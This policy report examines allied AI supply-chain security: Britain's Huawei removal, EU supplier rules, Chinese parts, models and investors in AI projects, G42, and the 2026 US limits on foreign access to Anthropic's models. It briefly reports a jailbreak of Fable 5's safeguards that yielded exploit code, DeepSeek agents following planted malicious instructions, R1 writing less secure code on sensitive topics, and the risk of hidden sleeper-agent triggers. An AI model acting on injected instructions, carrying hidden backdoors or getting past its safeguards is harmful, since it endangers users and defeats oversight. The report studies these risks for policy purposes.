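American rules on chips had far more effect. In May 2019 the United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology, but the NCSC judged the consequences manageable. The rule generally covered products with more than 25% American content, and Huawei had stockpiled parts. A second, much broader rule, announced on 15 May 2020, stopped chipmakers anywhere from using American tools to make Huawei-designed chips without an American licence.

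The NCSC saw two realistic ways for Huawei to keep supplying Britain. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, which was risky given its record in software engineering, or it could make chips without American tools, which the NCSC would normally expect to take decades. Either way, the new US rule would leave British analysts assessing unfamiliar equipment made in a hurry, which would be harder to trust. The rule also threatened to stop Huawei from sending products and designs to HCSEC, the laboratory that checked its equipment, because HCSEC legally belonged to a company under sanctions.

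Two months later, on 14 July, Britain reversed its decision. Dowden (2020) told parliament in *2020 Statement on Huawei* that the new sanctions were the first that could severely affect Huawei's ability to supply Britain. The sequence supports the view that the sanctions prompted the reversal, since more than a year of warnings had not led to a ban.

But sanctions explain only part of the decision. The NCSC advised against buying redesigned 5G equipment, but it was prepared to keep overseeing what operators had already installed. It also warned that quickly removing all Huawei equipment from Britain's fixed and mobile networks would be far riskier than keeping it. The order to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027 went beyond this advice and probably had more to do with politics. In March, 38 MPs from the governing Conservative party had voted for an earlier removal deadline,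 and relations with China had worsened over Hong Kong.

### Costs, delays and progress by 2026

Dowden expected the measures to cost up to £2 billion and delay Britain's 5G networks by two to three years, PoliticsHome reported. BT, the largest operator, later put its own cost at £500 million, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. Executives from BT and Vodafone told a House of Commons committee that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of BT's 4G access network and roughly a third of Vodafone's. The government gave the companies about seven and a half years to remove the equipment. Both had said they needed at least five, and BT would have preferred seven (TelecomLead's *Vodafone and BT need five years to remove Huawei equipment*).

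Some operators still fell behind. The UK government had proposed January 2023 as the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from network cores. In *2022 Statement of the 5G Network Removal of Huawei Equipment*, Donelan (2022) moved it to December 2023 because keeping the earlier date could have caused outages for millions of customers. BT missed the new deadline, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024).

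By March 2026 BT had removed Huawei from its 5G access network and most of its 4G access network. The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026) reports that BT split the work equally between Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia, and that its technology chief thought both had improved a great deal. The other operators are harder to judge. In April Ofcom told a member of the public that it held no list of breaches and that the responsible ministry would have this information (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

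Removing Huawei's equipment may have slowed 5G for customers. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) cites median 5G download speeds of 115 megabits per second in London and 185 in Glasgow. However, the person blaming the removal work runs a company that sells signal boosters, and London's crowded networks and dense buildings could also explain the difference.

### Europe's slow move to binding rules

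In January 2020 the European Union published a voluntary "toolbox" that advised members to restrict high-risk suppliers in 5G networks. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 members had used their powers to do so. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make these restrictions compulsory, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 European Commission proposes mandatory phase out* (2026). Once the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have up to 36 months to remove key components made by those suppliers.

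Member governments have since weakened the draft. They asked for a more flexible deadline that would depend on the level of risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). At the end of November they reportedly dropped a power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. The EU could still exclude individual companies (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, 2026), so Huawei is likely to remain exposed to restrictions (Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

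Estimates of the cost vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Mobile operators' costs | €3.4–4.3 billion a year |
| GSMA, the mobile operators' lobby | Direct cost of replacing equipment in EU telecoms networks | €30–40 billion |
| KPMG, for China's chamber of commerce in the EU | Replacing Chinese suppliers in 18 sectors, 2026–2030 | €367.8 billion |

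Published accounts disagree even on the Commission's total. ICTbusiness' *HRV rip out could cost EU up to EUR40 billion* multiplies the yearly figure by five to get €17–22 billion, while Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy, multiplies it by three to get €10–13 billion. Strand Consult finds the Commission's figures broadly consistent with what happened in countries that have already replaced such equipment. The two higher estimates, in GSMA's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* and The Next Web's *Chinese chamber of commerce puts a $432bn price tag*, come from organisations whose members would pay for the removal or lose sales.

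Their warning about competition is more persuasive. GSMA's research arm expects mobile equipment prices to rise by 24% once European operators have fewer suppliers. In October 2026 the heads of 17 operators also warned that removing the equipment could use up the money they need for 5G and 6G, according to the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

### Agreeing on what makes a supplier trustworthy

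Allies did come to ask similar questions about suppliers. Officials from 32 countries discussed 5G security at a conference in Prague in May 2019, and the chair issued non-binding proposals advising governments to consider how far another state could influence a supplier. The EU's criteria include a supplier's ownership, its ties to its government, and whether its home country has democratic checks on state power. The Commission's 2026 draft again covers the likelihood that a foreign state could make a supplier disrupt a service or hide weaknesses in a product, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026).

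Governments that shared criteria still made different decisions, because each chose how much risk to accept and how much to pay. Germany's last deadline will fall eleven years after Australia's ban. An AI project that needed every member to apply the same supplier rules from the start could not wait that long. It could write the rules into its founding agreement, before members bought equipment they would later have to remove.

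### Are there an Ericsson and a Nokia for AI?

Britain's decisions on Huawei depended heavily on whether other suppliers were available. It could exclude Huawei from new 5G access networks because Ericsson and Nokia remained. In the same month that the NCSC advised this exclusion, it advised letting fibre broadband operators keep buying from Huawei for a few more years. Nokia was the only established alternative in fibre, and the NCSC thought that relying on a single supplier would be more dangerous.

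AI data centres are in some ways closer to the fibre case. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and its main competitors, such as AMD and Google, are also American. Allies could buy from these companies to avoid Chinese suppliers, but they would find no equivalent of Ericsson or Nokia if they wanted to avoid depending on the United States, and the choice of frontier models is just as narrow.

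An AI project also has no single company to exclude. Huawei sold large parts of a network under its own name, so governments knew what to ban and operators knew which equipment to remove. Chinese parts, models and investment can each enter an AI project separately, sometimes through a supplier from a friendly country.

AI models and chips would in one respect be easier to replace than Huawei's equipment. Engineers had to visit thousands of masts to remove that equipment. A customer can stop using a model accessed over a network in a day, though it may need months to test another and adapt its own software. Operators of AI data centres also replace chips every few years, so a ban on new purchases would remove most old equipment sooner than in a phone network.

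Testing an AI model would be harder than testing Huawei's equipment. HCSEC's analysts could read Huawei's source code and build a program from it to check that it matched the one Huawei supplied, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Partners can confirm that they received the same file the testers examined, but they would have to repeat the whole costly training run to confirm how the developer made it. Even then, small differences in the order of the calculations could produce different weights.

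### When the foreign supplier is American

The argument about updates applies to any foreign supplier. An American developer that runs a model for an ally can change the model's behaviour, limit what it will answer or switch it off, and American law can compel the developer to act, as export controls did with Anthropic's Fable 5. Since 2018 the CLOUD Act has allowed American authorities to demand data that American companies control, even when the companies store it abroad.

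Allies have good reasons to treat the United States and China differently. American companies can challenge their government in independent courts, and the United States has defence treaties with many of the countries that use its technology. The EU's criteria count such safeguards in a supplier's favour. But these safeguards protect better against secret sabotage than against a lawful decision to end a service, which needs no hostile intent.

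In 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre feared that further American sanctions could stop Huawei from repairing equipment in British networks, and recommended that Britain develop its own ability to maintain the equipment. Although Huawei is a Chinese company, the American government was the one most likely to interrupt its service.

European governments have been reluctant to apply this reasoning to American companies. One draft of an EU security label for cloud services would have required non-EU providers to form joint ventures with European companies. The EU dropped the requirement after industry criticism and instead asked providers for information such as where they store their data, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme*. Customers could use that information to work out which country's courts could demand their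 data, but disclosure would not keep the service running if the US government ordered the provider to stop.

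## How exposed are allied AI projects to Chinese suppliers, models and investors?

A joint project that bought nothing from Huawei could still use Chinese batteries, adapt a Chinese model or take money from a fund with Chinese partners. Each would give China different powers.

| Connection | What China could see | What it could alter | Could it interrupt the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling equipment | Little, except how busy the site is | Settings, if the maker has remote access | Yes, with remote access or by withholding spare parts |
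| Network equipment | Unencrypted traffic, and which machines communicate | The equipment's software | Yes |
| Downloaded Chinese model | Nothing, if the model has no outside connection | The model's behaviour, but only before the download | No, but it could withhold later versions |
| Chinese model used over the internet | Every question | Any answer, at any time | Yes |
| Shareholder | Whatever its rights allow | Company decisions, if it has enough votes | By refusing further money |

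China could also influence a project without doing any of these things. A shareholder can argue for a friendlier policy towards China, and a model can give answers that follow the Chinese government's line.

### Equipment in the data centre

Chinese companies are major suppliers of some less visible parts of a data centre. According to the International Energy Agency, China makes more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide. Data centres use batteries to keep running after a power cut until their generators start. They also need large numbers of optical transceivers, small modules that turn electrical signals into light so that thousands of chips can exchange data over fibre. The market research company LightCounting ranked China's Innolight as the largest supplier of optical transceivers in 2024.

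A transceiver handles all the data on its link, but a tampered one would still need a way to get copies out of the building. It could more easily be made to fail at a chosen moment. Power equipment is more worrying when its maker can reach it over the internet for maintenance. Inverters, for example, convert current from solar panels and batteries into the kind buildings use. In November 2024 a signal from China disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers.

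Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. That August the US Federal Highway Administration warned of similar radios in equipment that powers roadside systems. A hidden radio bypasses the firewall meant to block outside access. Neither account showed that anyone had used the radios for sabotage, and neither concerned an AI data centre.

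Lithuania bars Chinese suppliers from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery sites but lets owners keep the equipment, which is cheaper than replacing it. An AI project could do the same and check new deliveries for radios, but its own staff would then have to install updates.

Allies that want to restrict Chinese equipment in data centres can't simply copy an American rule. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the Trump administration had shelved planned restrictions on sales of such equipment for American data centres ahead of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. A joint project might have to write its own rule and persuade its American partners to follow it.

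### National models with Chinese parts

Many countries that can't afford to train a frontier model adapt one whose weights anyone can download. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, gives the example of Singapore, whose national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The analysis argues that American limits on access to closed models will push more countries to adapt open ones.

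Singapore's programme released a Qwen-based version of its Southeast Asian model, SEA-LION, in November 2025. It had also built a version on Google's Gemma, so it was not tied to one supplier. If it had to abandon Qwen, it could keep its regional texts and repeat the extra training on another model.

South Korea set a stricter test for its "sovereign" AI model. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to compete to build one, with publicly funded computing power for the best. In January 2026 it eliminated two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had used a vision encoder from Qwen, including its weights. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Naver replied that it had trained the core of the model itself and could replace the encoder, but the government ruled that the model did not meet its originality requirement.

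Another entrant, Upstage, was accused of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu, because some of the two models' weights had a high cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. But it can mislead when all the numbers are close to 1, as they often are in the layers that the accuser compared. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their correlation is −0.5. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts and stayed in the contest, and the accuser apologised.

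Using Chinese weights creates more dependence than using a published Chinese design, because the new owner relies on training it did not see. Using a published design gives its inventors no access to the resulting model. The risk with Naver's encoder was that it might misread certain images, by accident or by design, though it could not have sent anyone's pictures to Alibaba by itself.

### Hidden behaviour and leaks

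The risk of a data leak depends mainly on where a model runs. South Korea's privacy regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek's app had sent users' questions to a company in China without their consent. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a closed network avoids this problem, because weights cannot open a connection. The operator should still get the software that runs them from a trusted source and check it, since that software can open connections.

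A locally run model can still leak data if it can browse the web or send email. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported that agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Anyone could exploit this weakness without help from DeepSeek or the Chinese state.

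Hidden behaviour in a model is harder to rule out. The security company CrowdStrike found in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. The rate was 19% without such words and 27% when the request described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned it.

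A planted "sleeper agent" could be much harder to find, because testers would have to guess what triggers it, and further training on Korean or Malay texts would not reliably remove it. The new owner can limit the damage by giving the model few permissions and having people or an unrelated model check its code. A Chinese model that translates public documents is therefore a much smaller risk than one that writes software for the data centre holding an ally's frontier weights.

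China can't switch off a model that has already been downloaded, but it has been considering export controls on its models and chips, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. If it imposes them, governments that turned to Chinese models to avoid an American cut-off could lose access to newer versions.

### Why a shareholder can be acceptable in one country and not in another

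Allied governments screen foreign investment in quite different ways:

| Government | What it screens | Treatment of allies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign control of any business, and smaller stakes in sensitive ones that bring access or influence | Lighter rules for investors from "excepted" states |
| Britain | Stakes above 25% in 17 sectors, including AI, must be notified; officials can call in other deals | No exempt countries, and British buyers are covered too |
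| European Union | Members decide; a revision agreed in December 2025 would make all of them screen fields such as AI | Members' own investors are mostly outside the system |
| Japan | Stakes from 1% in listed companies in sensitive sectors | No exempt countries, but many passive investors need not notify |
| South Korea | Mainly takeovers of companies with nationally important technology | No general exemption |
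| Canada | Stakes of any size that may harm national security | No exempt countries |

The American list of excepted states began in 2020 with Australia, Britain and Canada, and New Zealand joined in 2022. It therefore covers the rest of Five Eyes but leaves out Japan, South Korea and every member of the EU. The benefit of being listed is limited, because the United States can still review any purchase that gives a foreigner control. For smaller stakes, the investor must also qualify. At least three-quarters of its board must be citizens only of the United States or excepted states, and any foreign shareholder with 10% or more must come from an excepted state.

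Suppose a Gulf state's fund owns 15% of a Canadian AI company, and Canada has reviewed and approved the investment. The company now wants to buy 5% of an American partner and see its unpublished technical work. Because of the fund's stake, the company can't use an exemption it could otherwise have qualified for, and the American government can review the purchase, impose conditions or block it. Canada's approval doesn't bind the American government, because it covered only the fund's investment in Canada.

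If a Chinese company had put up 40% of the fund's money, its share of the Canadian company's profits would be 6% (40% of the fund's 15%). The Chinese company might have no votes, or it might have a private right to be consulted. A government that checked only the share register would see the fund's name, but not the Chinese company or its rights.

When allies disagree about Chinese investment, one country's decision can expose others that had no say in it. Chinese ownership of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which belongs to Wingtech, gave Beijing a way to interrupt supplies to other countries. In 2022 Britain ordered Nexperia to sell most of a chip factory in Wales, while the Netherlands left Nexperia itself under Chinese ownership. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia's decisions, and China responded by blocking exports from the company's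 Chinese plant. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

Even a small stake can cause problems for a company. An affiliate of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, bought 1% of the American chipmaker Cerebras for $40 million in 2021. Semafor (2025) reported that ties to G42, which was also the chipmaker's biggest customer, had delayed Cerebras' plans to go public. By December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor.

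Members of a joint project could avoid some of this by agreeing on one ownership test for contractors and accepting one another's results. But they would also have to judge the Americans' investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that G42 helped to found, was among the first four investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. A European government that had to give up Chinese money might reasonably ask why MGX's investment was treated differently.

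### What G42 gave up for American chips

G42 is the best test so far of whether a company can credibly replace Chinese connections with American ones. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A US House committee alleged, in a letter quoted by The Washington Institute, that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies that supported the Chinese military. The Financial Times, as cited by Middle East Eye, reported that American intelligence learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese missiles. That report relies on unnamed sources and does not establish that G42 knew about the military use.

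In December 2023 Xiao said G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, according to Fortune (2023). The company also said it had sold its holdings in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The following April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. According to Microsoft (2024), the two companies drew up a binding agreement on security and compliance in consultation with the US and UAE governments. A White House official, quoted by Fortune (2024), called working with Microsoft instead of Huawei "generally a positive development".

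The fullest outside account is CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by four American researchers who visited in late 2024. The UAE paid travel costs for some of the delegation but had no say in the text. G42 told the researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, one of the few public figures for Chinese equipment in data centres anywhere. A G42 representative admitted that much of it had already depreciated considerably. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

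The visitors toured one data centre and found its protections consistent with normal commercial practice, which may not stop a state attacker. They could not verify everything G42 said. A G42 executive complained that the cost of compliance was already driving customers to less strict competitors.

The doubts about G42's Chinese holdings were more serious. Bloomberg had reported that the holdings went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon. If so, G42 no longer owned them, but Sheikh Tahnoon still had influence over both G42 and the holdings. CSIS also pointed out that e&, a state-owned telecoms company, kept working with Huawei while it owned 40% of the company building Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. e& has since sold that stake.

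Even if American chips replace Huawei's servers, a customer in China could rent the chips' computing power over the internet. In October 2025, Washington reportedly approved chip exports to American companies in the UAE but not to G42 (Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). A month later it let G42 buy chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, on condition that G42 met strict security and reporting requirements (Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025)).

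G42 then offered to let the Americans monitor its U.S.-made AI chips. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* describes a plan to verify the chips' location and continuously track how they are used. G42 says it also screens staff and keeps the regulated systems separate from others. Such monitoring would provide far more information than Microsoft's staff could get by watching equipment leave a building. But login records don't show whether a customer is a front for someone else, so G42 also has to investigate its customers.

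In July 2026 the United States went further with a rule that let the UAE government, the Emirati AI company G42, its subsidiary Core42 and several American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without individual licences (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The rule also put the UAE in a group of favoured countries that includes NATO members. According to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), the UAE is the only country in the group outside the international export control regimes.

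Critics question the motives for the American approval as well as its security risks. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee suggested a possible "pay to play" scheme. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a similar suggestion at a hearing in February and said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. The difficulty for allies is that an American approval may reflect a commercial or diplomatic bargain as well as a judgement about security.

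G42's approved status expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise, according to the law firm Steptoe. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 are expected to become American companies by then or apply again. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies but had made no final decision.

After G42 had removed its Chinese equipment, sold its shares in Chinese companies and opened its data centres to American monitoring, the US government still wanted it to change its nationality. Few middle powers could accept such terms for a company they had founded to gain some independence.

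## What happened when Washington restricted allied access to AI models in 2026?

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed an American government licence to let any foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, use its two newest models. Washington then had OpenAI limit the release of a new model, and later asked both companies to withhold new models from British government testers until American agencies had examined them.

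### Who could use Mythos before June

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company thought the model was so good at finding software flaws that selling it to everyone would be too risky, so it offered the model only to a limited group of companies and institutions. They could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. By early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access through this programme, Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

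Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few foreign government bodies that could initially evaluate Mythos. AISI found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginner-level hacking tasks. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European Union institutions also openly demanded access.

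At this stage a company, Anthropic, was deciding which allies got access first. It announced on 2 June that it was widening access, according to RUSI. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that organisations in more than 15 countries had received Mythos by mid-June, including some in healthcare, power and water.

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. It also directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The order states that it does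 not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. It does not mention allied governments.

RUSI contrasts the American scheme with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials examine models but sets out their powers in a published law. Because the American threshold is classified, an ally cannot work out for itself which models the scheme will cover.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, which passed requests about subjects such as hacking to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners. AISI and the American government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

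Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers, including Americans, from all but its older models.

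The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic replied publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

The letter based access on nationality and made no allowance for alliances or vetting. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter's definition of a foreign person excludes lawful residents of the United States. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in California could therefore have used Fable 5, but a GCHQ codebreaker with Britain's highest clearance could not.

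Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The rule he cited concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

Lawyers also questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the rules, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to a model is an export only if it "releases" technology, and a user sees only the model's answers. The government could argue that a user who collects enough answers can distill the model. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. A company sued over the order on 23 June.

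These doubts would not help an ally that wanted a hosted copy. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both regard the weights as technology in their own right, so sending them abroad is much more clearly an export. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a rule that would have put model weights on the export control list, but Washington could impose a licence requirement on them by letter just as quickly. It could also use a letter to stop British or Japanese researchers on a joint project in the United States from working with weights they had helped to produce.

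### How Anthropic got its models back

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic's tests were sound, foreigners cut off by the order could still use other models to do what the researchers had done with Fable 5.

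Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Washington restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in practice a set of American organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's international partners, so foreign hospitals and power companies had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than American ones.

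Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The two sides settled everything by letter and in private talks, and customers had no say.

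Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Allies that rely on supporters in the Pentagon or State Department to object to such an order might therefore find that those supporters were not consulted.

### What became of the "trusted partners" idea

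The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, three days after the letter. According to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, several delegations talked with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, about wider access for "trusted partners", which one diplomat said could be countries or companies. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, reportedly asked for a British exemption. A source defended the restriction as "America making sure the technology is protected", according to a New York Post report copied by the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

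European leaders also met Trump and the heads of the AI companies, but RUSI says nothing conclusive came of it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that an access scheme for only some countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between them and the rest. It noted that the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals to collective decisions, which made a scheme agreed by the whole G7 less likely.

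The next restriction was a request rather than a legal order. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and the government wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company did not want this to become the long-term arrangement. By 10 July the government had approved the wider release, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

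NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc, summarising a pre-summit Politico report, expected access to AI models to barely come up in official business, although Washington's policy changes had frustrated European allies. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could also use any capability available to their adversaries, if they moved first. That argument depends on allies receiving new models early.

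Later that month, the American government took a larger part in choosing who could use the models. CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners in their cybersecurity programmes, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The arrangement is hard to call fully voluntary so soon after an order backed by criminal penalties. The companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, as RUSI thinks giving the American government early access can help a developer win government contracts.

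In August the administration finished its framework for testing advanced models but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. An allied government would have to ask one of those American companies how Washington planned to treat it, and the company might not be free to answer.

By early December, no G7 member, including the United States, appeared to have announced a finished scheme for allied countries. The United States had come to use "trusted partners" to mean organisations it approved, and allied governments had no fixed place among them.

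### Britain's institute loses its early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to approved American organisations, without first giving it to AISI for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. According to the Financial Times, comparable American bodies did get access, and British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist.

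The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 that same month, when Americans already had a newer model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. EU institutions had been asking for access since the first version of Mythos.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Trump had met Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, two days before the report.

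A senior American official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If the policy already existed, it had not previously excluded Britain, since AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch.

AISI had no legal right to access any of these models. Developers had voluntarily let it test their models since its creation in 2023, so British officials could not insist on access when a company changed its mind at American request. The institute's skill, its large budget and Britain's membership of Five Eyes did not protect its access.

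The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to questions about the reversal. Accounts of the change do not mention a written guarantee. Britain was meanwhile preparing to push for stricter AI security and international regulation, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

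### The NSA's unannounced reviews

Some restrictions may never have become public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew and occasionally slows them down. It also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several models. VandeHei compared the practice to a secret system of regulation and could not find out why the government kept it quiet.

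The report relies on private conversations and names none of the models, but it fits what the NSA had said openly. In August the agency's deputy director said that it wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

If the report is right, an ally could lose access to a model without learning that it existed, and so could not complain or prepare. Britain might still hear of the model through Five Eyes, but Germany and Japan have no equally close arrangement.

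### Three reasons for restricting access

American officials have justified restrictions by citing a suspected flaw in a model's safeguards, the danger from China, and the need for American agencies to see new models first. People often conflate these reasons in public debate, although each calls for different restrictions and a different response from allies.

| Reason | Who it would justify excluding | What could remove the concern |
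|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the safeguards | Every user, including Americans | A repair that testers accept |
| Theft or misuse by China | Customers nobody has checked, and sites that cannot protect the weights | Customer checks and stronger security |
| American agencies go first | Every foreign government, for a limited time | A change in American policy |

The suspected flaw very probably triggered the June order, since the government acted after learning of Amazon's report and lifted the controls once Anthropic had trained a new classifier. But the flaw does not explain why the order applied only to foreigners, because American criminals could use the same jailbreak. One likely explanation is that export law was the quickest tool available, and it covers only exports and foreigners. The president had ruled out compulsory licensing under his own order ten days earlier.

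The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited reflects fear of China. When he lifted the controls, he also referred to "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is when a product reaches a forbidden user through a permitted one. DW reports that the administration worried about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia, and that the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

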